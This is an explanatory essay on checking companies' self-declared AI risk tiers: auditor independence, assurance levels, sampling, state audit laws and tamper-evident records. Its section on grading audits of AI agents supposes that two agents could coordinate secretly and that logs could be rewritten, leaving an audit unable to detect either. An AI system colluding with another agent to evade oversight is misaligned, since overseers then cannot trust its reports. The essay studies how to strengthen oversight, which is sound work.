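Neither paper reports a randomised experiment. Companies chose whether to disclose, and those that did may already have been planning to improve. The disclosures also differ from most classification inputs, because a company that reports its own violation gives the regulator evidence against itself, while one that declares its software a clerical aid is asking for lighter treatment. OpenAI's precautionary "High" rating for GPT-5.3-Codex is closer to reporting a violation, since it brought extra duties. Toffel and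 Short's results are a reason to give some credit for a declaration that adds duties, but not for a claim to be exempt.

### What carries over to AI

In Denmark, Germany and Gujarat, researchers could check the reported figure against more reliable evidence: a thorough audit, a later default or a second pollution reading. Some AI inputs, such as training compute and a hiring tool's selection rates, can be checked in a similar way. A capability level is harder to check because experts do not agree on how to measure it, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. If a second evaluator's figure differs from the developer's, it may be impossible to tell which is wrong.

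Repeat checks could work better for AI than for pollution in one respect. A plant's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can store an exact copy of a model and let an outside evaluator run the same test later. The evaluator would need access to that copy and to the original settings.

The conflict of interest in Gujarat also exists wherever an AI company chooses and pays its evaluator. Random assignment is easier when there are many similar companies and many interchangeable auditors, as with New York's employers and their bias auditors. It is harder for the most advanced AI models, because few companies develop them and few evaluators can test them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn about a client, and longer assignments would suit AI developers too.

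Bias in a company's self-reports is harder to detect when there are few cases to check. Suppose a bank estimates a 1.8% probability of default for each of 10,000 loans, and 250 borrowers default instead of the expected 180. If the defaults were independent, chance alone would almost never produce so large a gap. An AI developer, by contrast, might release five major models in a year and place one of them in too low a category. That could be an honest mistake, and a regulator would have to wait years for enough cases to see a pattern.

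German banks had to use a risk model for three years before supervisors would approve it, and pollution limits in Gujarat applied to the same few substances throughout the experiment. AI developers may not keep their models or tests unchanged for that long. OpenAI began rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* 16 months after publishing the 2025 version. If a developer changes the definition of a level between two models, a lower rating for the newer one may reflect the new definition rather than a safer model.

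## Independent verification of the category

The reforms in Gujarat made auditors more truthful about the plants they visited, but did little about plants that claimed they needed no audit. Similarly, an independent auditor of an AI system can report honestly without verifying the category its maker declared. Suppose the maker of the CV-screening program declares it a clerical aid and hires a firm with no ties to the maker to audit it in that category. The firm checks 5,000 converted CVs and correctly reports that the program copied 99.8% of dates and job titles without error. It never looks for scores, because a clerical aid wouldn't produce any.

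Verifying the category starts with checking whether the program belongs in the light tier. The designer of this check must decide who appoints and pays the checker, what evidence the checker uses, how many declarations to examine, and what happens if the checker and the company disagree.

### Who appoints and pays the checker

Philanthropists and AI companies fund most of the organisations that evaluate AI, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate the conditions, so an evaluator that hopes to test a developer's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Illinois and California forbid auditors to accept fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. These incentives are the basis for the objection that companies will capture their auditors.

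One response is to have someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and business customers in regulated sectors. Insurers have reason to want accurate assessments because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But an insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million has little reason to assess losses above that amount. A regulator's fund would resemble the central fund in Gujarat, but governments can be biased too, for instance if officials want a national company to succeed. Brundage and colleagues recommend no model because there is so little evidence, and they call for urgent research.

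Limiting how much an auditor depends on any one client would also help, but this is hard to do in a small industry. Other fields often cap the fees from one client at 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual total. An auditor whose only clients were six leading AI developers of equal size would get about 17% from each, so it would need other work to meet the limit. Many AI experts also own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members do so if they disclose it.

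### Grading an auditor's independence

Payment is only one threat to independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade audits of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) on three criteria, each from 0 to 3. The table simplifies their definitions.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the audited system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same AI model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
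| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited party hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with an outside witness, which expose later changes |
| 3 | Someone appointed and paid by a third party, such as a regulator or insurer | No shared AI components | Records from secure hardware that proves which code ran, which also expose invented entries |

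The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator's auditor uses the audited system's own AI model to review that system's account of its work, the grades are 3, 0 and 0, so the overall grade is 0.

When auditors use AI to do the checking, similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so hiring several vendors helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of nine AI judges from seven model families, whose combined verdicts were worth only about two independent opinions.

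They calculate what this could mean for an AI agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts. A company's internal audit team checks the agent with a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. In their mathematical model, this audit finds and reports only 5.9% of the missed faults that the logs could reveal. The figure follows from three assumed values:

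- Each agent misses 10% of faults.
- Of the faults that one agent misses, 90% are ones that both miss for a shared reason.
- The internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds.

If there are 1,000 faults, the first agent misses 100. The second agent misses 90 of those for the shared reason and catches about 9.9 of the other ten. The team reports 60% of the faults the second agent catches, or about 5.9 of the 100 that the first agent missed.

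The result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% with other plausible values for the shared misses and the reporting rate. Ghanem and Al-Bander also consider two kinds of fault that the provider's logs could not reveal: an operator rewriting the log, and secret coordination between the two agents. The audit finds neither fault, whatever the values for the shared misses and the reporting rate. All of these figures follow from the assumptions, and none comes from a real audit.

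The calculation shows that an outside auditor is not always the best choice. Measured on the faults each is worst at finding, an outside firm with tamper-evident records but the same model family finds and reports 8.9%, while an internal team with different technology and evidence from secure hardware finds and reports 51.6%. The internal team gets an overall grade of only 1 because of who controls it, yet it does better than an audit with a 2 in every respect, which finds and reports 45.8%. The overall grade, which is the lowest of the three, can therefore mislead, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three. They still use the lowest grade as the overall grade, partly because an average overstated the protection in 92% of the 64 possible combinations of grades, compared with 27% for the lowest grade.

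Their calculation concerns errors in an agent's work, not false risk tiers, but the grades also help in assessing the CV program. Suppose the maker hires an outside firm whose staff read the program's log themselves. The firm gets a 2 for control and a 3 for technology, since people share no AI components with the program. The evidence gets a 1 because the maker controls the log, so the overall grade is 1. A regulator's inspector who read the same log would get no higher grade. Asking employers for the ranked lists they received would help more, because the maker cannot alter their copies. The grades do not show what a record leaves out, so a separate statement of the record's scope is also needed.

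### What each assurance level could miss

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which combine many of these choices into a single label. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | A false input that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | An understated compute figure, or a dangerous ability that only skilled testers could bring out |
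| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | A compute total that omits a secret training run |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuous access; several million dollars a year | A figure from monitoring equipment that the company has tampered with |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | A figure falsified by a method that the designers of the checks did not foresee |

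At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests on one system, read a limited set of internal documents and interview key staff. They take most of the company's statements at face value. They could discover that a model easily writes working attack code despite its low declared level, but probably not that the company had left a quarter of its computation out of the reported total.

At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, which can reveal whether it reported only its most favourable results. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They see compute records and samples of training logs, which might contradict an understated compute total. But Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower levels will have to take claims about compute largely on trust.

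AAL-3 gives auditors access to every model and a full account of the company's computing, which should reveal any major hidden training run. It also requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. AAL-4 adds hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and several audit teams that the company did not choose.

A developer can also influence the result by choosing which model to submit. Large developers have research models, early versions for partners and special versions for particular customers. An accurate report on the best-behaved model might be a poor guide to the others. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company.

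They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers near the state of the art and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At those levels, auditors can find carelessness and some selective reporting. They are less likely to find deliberate fraud, so a developer that knowingly reported a false compute figure would have a good chance of escaping detection. Audits at these levels would still be a real improvement if most wrong classifications come from carelessness, as HMRC's figures suggest for unpaid tax.

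### How many declarations to check

A regulator with thousands of declarations cannot spend even a few days on each. Suppose companies have declared 200 systems low-risk, and 20 of the declarations (10%) are wrong. The regulator checks 20 at random and recognises every error it sees. Its chance of finding at least one is roughly

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

(The exact figure is 89%, because the regulator does not check the same system twice.)

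Each company with a wrong declaration has only a 20 in 200, or 10%, chance of review, even though the regulator has an 88% chance of finding at least one error. On average, the regulator finds two wrong declarations and misses the other 18. The sample also gives only a rough estimate of how common errors are. If the regulator finds two errors in 20 checks, a standard 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to 32%.

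Deterrence depends on the 10% detection probability, which is just above the CV maker's break-even rate of 8%. If reviewers miss 30% of the false declarations they examine, the probability falls to 7% and the CV maker gains on average by lying.

The regulator could do better by first looking for warning signs, such as advertisements that promise employers a shortlist. Suppose it finds them for 40 of the 200 systems, including 12 of the 20 with wrong declarations. The table compares three ways to use the same 20 checks.

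| Checks | Chance of review with warning signs | Chance of review without them | Average number of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 10% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 16 with warning signs, 4 without | 40% | 2.5% | 5.0 |
| 7 with warning signs, 13 without | 17.5% | 8.1% | 2.75 |

The second plan finds the most errors, but a company that removes the word "shortlist" from its website cuts its chance of review from 40% to 2.5%, which favours calculating companies over careless ones. The third plan keeps every company's chance just above the 8% break-even rate and still finds more errors than random checks. Warning signs that the company cannot remove, such as complaints from applicants, would make it safer to concentrate the checks.

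### Doubtful cases and disagreements

A regulator can also have fewer declarations to check if it refuses incomplete ones. Suppose every filing must include a sample of the system's output, but companies omit it from 30 of the 200 filings, and ten of those 30 declarations are wrong. If the regulator treats all 30 systems as high-risk until the samples arrive, none of those ten companies gets the lighter duties in the meantime. The regulator can then draw its 20 random checks from the other 170 filings, which raises each one's chance of review from 10% to 11.8%.

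This rule also burdens 20 companies whose declarations were correct, but they can end the burden by sending the sample. A company that sends a doctored sample has made a specific false statement, which is easier to prove than that it read "preparatory" cynically. Under a similar rule that Ghanem and Al-Bander apply to auditors, an auditor that does not disclose its technology can get at most a 1 in that respect. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

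A strict default makes less sense when the evidence is complete but the rule is unclear. It would put some companies in the wrong tier, because even experts cannot always classify a system, as the appliedAI Institute for Europe found with German start-ups. A regulator could instead rule on such cases quickly and publish the answers, so that the next company with a similar product has less freedom to choose its own tier.

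Even a good check achieves little if the company can ignore the result. Suppose the light category saves the CV maker €20,000 a month and the maker disputes a reviewer's finding for 18 months. If the light category applies during the dispute, the maker saves €360,000 even if it loses. The EU avoids this problem for the largest AI models because a provider that contests the presumption of systemic risk must meet the extra duties while the European Commission decides.

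Reviewers make mistakes too, so a company needs a way to contest their findings. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors and sending disputes over access to an independent mediator. Someone with the legal power to change the category must hear disputes about it. An auditor without that power can only describe the disagreement in a report, which the company may be able to redact.

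### What auditors can challenge in Illinois and California

Illinois requires annual audits, unlike California. The National Law Review reports that from 2028, Illinois developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor each year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other.

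California enacted two laws on auditors in September 2026. The text of the first, on CalMatters' page *SB 813* (2026), describes a voluntary scheme in which a state agency designates expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". These organizations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess. From 1 January 2029, the second law, AB 1405, will allow only auditors on a state register to sell audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters.

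| What could the auditor challenge? | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company needs an audit | Not unless the company has already hired an auditor | Nothing to challenge, since no company needs one |
| The scope of the audit | The law sets a minimum scope and gives access to the necessary material | The company and the auditor can largely agree the scope |
| The risk level the company declared | Perhaps, if the company's statement about it is misleading | The procedures behind it, or the level itself if the company agrees |
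| Compliance with the company's own safety framework | Yes | Yes, if the company requests such an audit |

In Illinois, a company that decides the law does not cover it hires no auditor, so nobody tests that decision. An auditor, once hired, has more scope to question the company's decisions about what the law covers. The Senate's text requires a public report on every new model above the compute threshold. An auditor checking compliance with that requirement could ask whether the developer had wrongly left a model out, though the text does not expressly allow the auditor to decide which models the law covers.

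The developer also sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework. If the framework sets a lenient threshold, a developer can follow it and pass. But the same part of the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could argue that a misleadingly low rating breaks the law. The developer has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably protect many favourable readings.

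The fines may not deter a company from skipping the audit. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, about the same as the lowest estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit. If the audit cost $1 million, and a company caught skipping it had to pay the maximum fine and still carry out the audit, skipping would save money on average whenever the chance of being caught was below 50%. The maximum fine rises to $3 million for later violations, and a large developer would also risk its reputation.

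California narrowed the scope of its audits as the bill developed. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes audits that would have tested whether an AI system itself complied with state law, or assessed it against an advanced safety standard. The final law defines the audits as audits of the internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer has a committee that assigns capability levels and keeps proper minutes, without judging whether the committee chose the right level.

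An audit can also help a company in court, because SB 813 makes the fact that an audit took place relevant, though not conclusive, in lawsuits over harm caused by an AI system. A company could try to gain this benefit from an audit that avoids its riskiest model. AB 1405 offers some protection. As Mondaq explains, it requires each report to state the audit's scope and limitations, so a court could see what the auditor left out. AB 1405 also bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit.

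California may go further. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state agency to recommend, by 16 November, whether designated auditors should work on site at leading AI companies. According to Mondaq, the agency also had to consider independent verification of the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Verifying risk assessments would come much closer to checking the declared category than auditing internal controls would.

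### The White House accord

Eleven days after Newsom's order, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as voluntary, so a company can stay outside by not signing, which gives it more control over coverage than it has in Illinois. A company that has signed could also keep its own view of a model's risk after its auditor disagreed, because the accord gives nobody the legal power to impose the stricter category. The auditor might still persuade the board, and the company might be embarrassed if it had to publish the disagreement.

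### Covering companies instead of models

Coverage needs less verification if a law bases it on facts that are hard to misstate, such as revenue. Financial auditors, lenders and tax authorities all examine a company's revenue, and a company that understated it to avoid an AI audit would look less successful to investors. Illinois counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates toward its $500 million threshold, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting itself into two companies.

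A company near the threshold still has some control over its revenue. With $505 million in sales, it could postpone $10 million of contracts from December to January and stay below the threshold for a year. But the postponed sales count towards the next year's total, so this would be difficult for a growing company to repeat.

The revenue test doesn't solve false compute reporting, because Illinois requires a company to exceed both thresholds. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could avoid the audit by reporting $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for a model that took $1.2 \times 10^{26}$. If the law covered every company with over $500 million in revenue that trains general-purpose models, the audit requirement would no longer depend on the compute figure.

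Such a law would include some companies whose models pose little risk, but these companies could apply for an exemption and supply evidence. Brundage and colleagues mention a similar idea, in which regulators with technical expertise quickly exempt companies that do not need an audit. The company would still supply the information, but it would have to submit a claim that someone reads. New York City and Illinois do not require this.

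Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A research company with no products could train one of the world's most capable models and earn almost nothing. A spending threshold would cover that company, since training a large model is expensive, and financial auditors check spending as well as revenue. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the most advanced AI by performance, and include general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. That definition follows capabilities more closely, but somebody has to measure them. They note that regulators more often use revenue, spending or compute because those thresholds are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. The two approaches could work well together if high revenue or spending brought a company under the law and tests of its models then determined how strict the audit should be.

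### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of experts

The cost objection is weak for large developers. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, an AAL-1 audit would cost between 0.06% and 0.12% of that revenue, and an AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% at the low end of the estimate. A start-up with €2 million in turnover could not afford either, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that small companies might decide not to launch a product if they had to pay for an audit.

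A check of the category can be much cheaper than a full audit. A reviewer of the CV program has to find out whether it scores applicants, not whether the scores are fair to women. A regulator could check the categories of a sample of small companies and require full audits only from those in the strict tier. SB 813 also directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, earlier audits that meet substantially similar requirements, which would avoid paying twice for the same work.

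Companies have better reasons to worry about secrecy, since an auditor who leaked a model could help competitors or criminals. The Illinois senate's text lets developers require auditors to work on company premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Brundage and colleagues describe software and secure hardware that let an outsider test a model without either side exposing its secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, though only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

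These precautions address the argument for refusing all access, but they make the auditor's work harder to check. An auditor who can't keep copies may be unable to show another reviewer why a model belongs in a higher category. The Illinois General Assembly text also lets the developer redact the audit report before the state's regulators receive it. At AAL-3, by contrast, an oversight body would receive the full report and could inspect the audit itself.

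The shortage of experts is harder to solve quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois's 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise. Lead auditors could hire specialists for particular tasks, such as testing a model's knowledge of biology. Some category checks need more common skills. An accountant could compare a reported number of chip-hours with a cloud bill, and an employment lawyer could judge whether a recruitment program ranks people.

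The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to get independent evaluations, but only if they can find qualified evaluators. A company's claim that it found none is therefore another self-reported input that determines whether an outside check takes place. The AI Office could verify the claim by asking which evaluators the company approached, what access and payment it offered, and why they declined.

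## Locked fields and records of changes

Even after a reviewer establishes that the CV-screening program ranks applicants, the maker can change the entry back to "clerical aid" if it can still edit the audit record. Four kinds of locked field restrict such changes in different ways.

| Kind of field | What the company can no longer do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else sets it | Enter a lighter category itself | The company gives that person misleading facts |
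| A formula calculates it from evidence | Choose a result that the evidence does not support | The company changes the evidence, or the formula is too lenient |
| It freezes after submission | Revise the entry after seeing the results | A false first entry stays in place, or a true one becomes outdated |
| It changes only with approval and a visible history | Change the entry alone or in secret | The approver accepts every request, or nobody reads the history |

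The US Defense Department sets the security level for its contracts, and a formula calculates Canada's impact level. Locking a field works well for facts that never change, such as the date of a product's first sale, but badly for a description of software that the maker updates every month.

### One audit form with five fields

Suppose the maker trained the language model behind its CV program. An invented audit scheme puts a system in the strict tier if it scores or ranks people, or if its model took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. The scheme's form could combine the four kinds of lock:

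| Field | Who sets it | When it locks | What reopens it | Who approves a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The maker; a regulator's reviewer compares the entry with advertising and sample output | When the reviewer accepts it | A new feature, new advertising or a credible complaint | The reviewer |
| Model version | The auditor, from the system under test | When testing starts | Any change to the model, its instructions, filters or tools | The auditor, who decides which tests to repeat |
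| Training compute | The maker, with the cloud company's bill attached | When the main training run ends | Further training, or a bill that contradicts the figure | The auditor |
| Test plan | The auditor, after hearing the maker's comments | Before the first result | A flaw in a test | A second auditor; the old plan and results stay in the report |
| Risk tier | The formula | When purpose and compute lock | A change to either, or an appeal | Nobody can edit it; the regulator rules on appeals |

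The test plan locks early because anyone who has seen the results can pick the measure that makes the program look best. Suppose a new version of the program is no fairer than the old one, and the maker compares them on 20 independent measures. If each has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, about 64%.

The auditor records the whole running system because a version number can be misleading. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of safety filters that shipped with most of its rules not loaded, without any warning. An auditor who checked only the package's name and version would have missed this.

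The fields also have to be linked. If an update in June adds ranking, the auditor will reopen the model version field. Unless that also reopens the intended purpose field, the outdated description of the program as a clerical aid will stay locked.

A lock can also protect a false first entry, if the reviewer accepted it by mistake and every correction needs a long approval. The scheme could let changes towards the strict tier take effect at once and require approval only for changes towards the light tier. It could also make the purpose entry expire after a year, so that the maker has to reconfirm it.

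Nobody can type in the risk tier, but a formula calculates it from the maker's entries, so it is only as reliable as those entries. Suppose the maker enters "converts and files documents" and a compute figure just below $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the formula returns the light tier. Even if the formula worked correctly, the tier is wrong if the program actually ranks applicants, or if the maker left out synthetic data that would have taken the total over the threshold.

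### Calculating results from evidence

One way to improve a calculated field is to replace the company's statements with evidence that others can inspect. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) does this for security risks. An assessor looks in specified files for evidence of up to 62 security controls, such as limits on how often a user can query a model, and scores each control from 0 (absent or weakest) to 3 (strongest). Fixed rules then calculate how feasible each of many known attacks would be. The attacks and the defences against them come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

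Each defence can have mandatory controls, $A$, and alternative controls that can substitute for one another, $B$. If $s_c$ is the score of control $c$, the strength of the defence is

$$\mu = \min\left(\min_{c \in A} s_c,\ \max_{c \in B} s_c\right).$$

If the mandatory controls score 2 and 1 and the alternatives score 0 and 3, the strength is 1, because the weakest mandatory control limits it. If any core defence against an attack has a strength of 0, the attack gets the highest feasibility level, 3, however strong the other defences are.

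Huang and colleagues used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check the rules over all possible scores. It ran 302 checks, such as whether a stronger control could make an attack appear easier, and found no errors. They also keep the rules in a signed, versioned file that logs each change and the reason for it, and each assessment identifies the version it used. A reader could then tell whether a better result came from a safer system or a new rule, which is hard when a developer revises its safety framework between models.

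The test covered five open-source AI projects and 54 attacks. It used only 15 of the 62 controls, because evidence of many others, such as internal reviews, is not normally in public files. Huang and colleagues first calculated what would happen if each project raised up to eight controls to the top score. Nine attacks in each project would then be at the lowest feasibility level, up from two in one project and none in the others. But at least 19 in each project would stay at the highest level.

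They then made real changes to copies of two projects, adding an automatic inventory of software components and an automatic security scan. In each project, one attack moved from level 1 to level 0. Such a small effect is plausible because two general controls cannot replace missing defences against particular attacks.

The scores still depended on human judgement. When two assessors independently scored the 15 controls for two projects, they gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and differed by more than one level in only one. Huang and colleagues therefore expect such disagreements to have little effect on the overall results. However, in seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not, and a 0 can be enough to put an attack at the highest level.

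Many disagreements arose where a document described a control but no file showed that the project enforced it. Developers write these documents, so a company could try to improve its score by describing controls it doesn't use. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing the lower score in doubtful cases. They also give a 0 when evidence is missing, so a company gains nothing by withholding a file.

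The person who writes the rules can also decide the result. When Huang and colleagues made every control mandatory, all 54 attacks were at the highest level in all five projects, before and after the hypothetical improvements. In real use, the system's owner would also supply or confirm how much harm each attack could do. Huang and colleagues avoided this self-reported input in their test by assuming the same level of harm for every attack.

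### Fingerprints and outside witnesses

A history of changes is little use if the company can rewrite it. A digital fingerprint, which is a short code that a program calculates from a file, can expose such rewriting. Changing even one character of the file gives a different code, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same code.

Suppose the auditor finishes the test plan on 1 March and sends its fingerprint to an outside witness, who records the date. Testing starts on 2 March. In June, anyone with the plan can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the witness's copy. The witness doesn't need to see the plan, so this works for confidential documents too. deVadoss's sealed audit works similarly.

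A fingerprint can reveal only changes made after it was lodged. If the CV program's maker deletes the applicant scores in April and lodges the log's fingerprint in May, the fingerprint will not reveal the deletion. A company that writes its own test plan could also lodge ten different plans and later reveal only the one that gave the best result, so the witness should number the submissions and publish the total.

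A log that grows every day needs a series of fingerprints, each covering all the earlier entries. If the maker later removes an entry from March, the log will no longer match the fingerprints the witness already holds. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare this with certificate transparency, a system of public logs for websites' security certificates.

An outside witness cannot tell whether an entry was true when the company made it. Secure hardware can expose invented entries unless an attacker has compromised the hardware. Permanent records also create a privacy problem, since a hiring log may contain applicants' personal data. Ghanem and Al-Bander would limit tamper-evident storage to the records that the audit's conclusion depends on.

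### What an intact record leaves out

An unaltered record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander report two examples from Certisyn, a company that provides verification infrastructure and records fingerprints of public web pages. Its register covered 3,413 addresses and 4,734 observations.

Certisyn's software read at most 8,388,608 bytes of a page. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of the page, and for 74 of them it stopped at exactly the limit. A fingerprint of such a reading is genuine, and an outside party can witness it, but it can't be used to detect changes past that point on the page.

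The other example concerns 298 pages whose fingerprints changed between observations. In 294 cases, the new page was exactly as long as the old one, so an accurate record of page lengths would have missed almost every change.

Certisyn measured its own system and has a commercial interest in such records. The company applied for a US patent in April 2026 on a way of anchoring verification records to public ledgers, according to a disclosure filed with the IETF, an internet standards body. The examples show that intact records can mislead, but not how often this happens in AI audits.

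Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to carry a declaration of its scope, which answers three questions. For the CV program's log of 10,000 scored applications, the answers might be:

- **Was the observation complete?** Yes, the log ran all month without interruption.
- **What population did it cover?** Applications that people submitted through employers' websites.
- **What did the maker exclude, and why?** 2,500 applications from recruitment agencies, because an older version of the program processed them.

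An auditor could then draw conclusions about website applicants but not about agency applicants. If the maker left the answers blank, the auditor could draw conclusions only about the 10,000 entries in the log. The declaration is also self-reported, so the auditor should check it against outside evidence. If employers' records showed 14,000 applications, the maker would have to explain the missing 1,500.

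### Clinical trials and the need to compare versions

Medical researchers have used public records of this kind for years. Before a clinical trial starts, they register its outcomes, the measures they will use to judge the treatment. The most important are called primary outcomes. Researchers can make most changes to an entry without anyone's approval, but registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov keep the old versions public.

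Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested in *COMPare* whether this prevents misreporting. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. They compared each trial's published outcomes with its original plan or, if no pre-trial plan was publicly available, with its registry entry.

Fifty-eight trials (87%) had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes that the researchers had not declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

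A changed outcome is not necessarily a sign of manipulation. Editors at one journal objected that planned outcomes can prove unsuitable. Goldacre and colleagues had allowed for this by counting a changed outcome as correct if the paper disclosed the change. They did not judge the researchers' motives or whether the changes could harm patients.

*The New England Journal of Medicine* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. This comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. They sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two journals rejected every letter they received.

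A reader who compares a paper with only the current registry entry can miss earlier changes. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, examined the full registry histories of 1,746 German trials and compared a random 292 with their publications. In 41 of the 292 (14%), the paper matched the latest entry but differed from an earlier version. Across the sample, 161 trials had changed a primary outcome after they began, and only two of the papers disclosed the change.

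Many of these changes were minor, such as added detail about a measurement. Major changes, such as adding or dropping a primary outcome, affected 67 trials. Registry entries changed more often for industry-sponsored trials than for others, which Holst and colleagues suggest may reflect better record-keeping. A long history of changes is therefore weak evidence of misconduct. Disclosure can be more common. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found that publications justified eight of 19 changes in a sample of COVID-19 trials.

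A record of changes is less useful if its first entry is late or vague. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* covers 559 published trials. Researchers registered 92 of them only after completing the study, and another 74 had no clear primary outcome in the registry. An AI test plan that promises only "appropriate safety tests" would cause the same problem, because almost any later report would match it.

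Software could make comparison much cheaper. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* used language models to compare original registry entries with results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov. The method found 96.1% of missing outcomes and 97.9% of added ones, at an estimated cost of $0.13 to $1.80 per trial, depending on the model. An AI audit scheme could similarly compare the first test plan with the final report. It could refuse to publish the report until the company or auditor had explained each difference, though a person would still have to judge the explanations.
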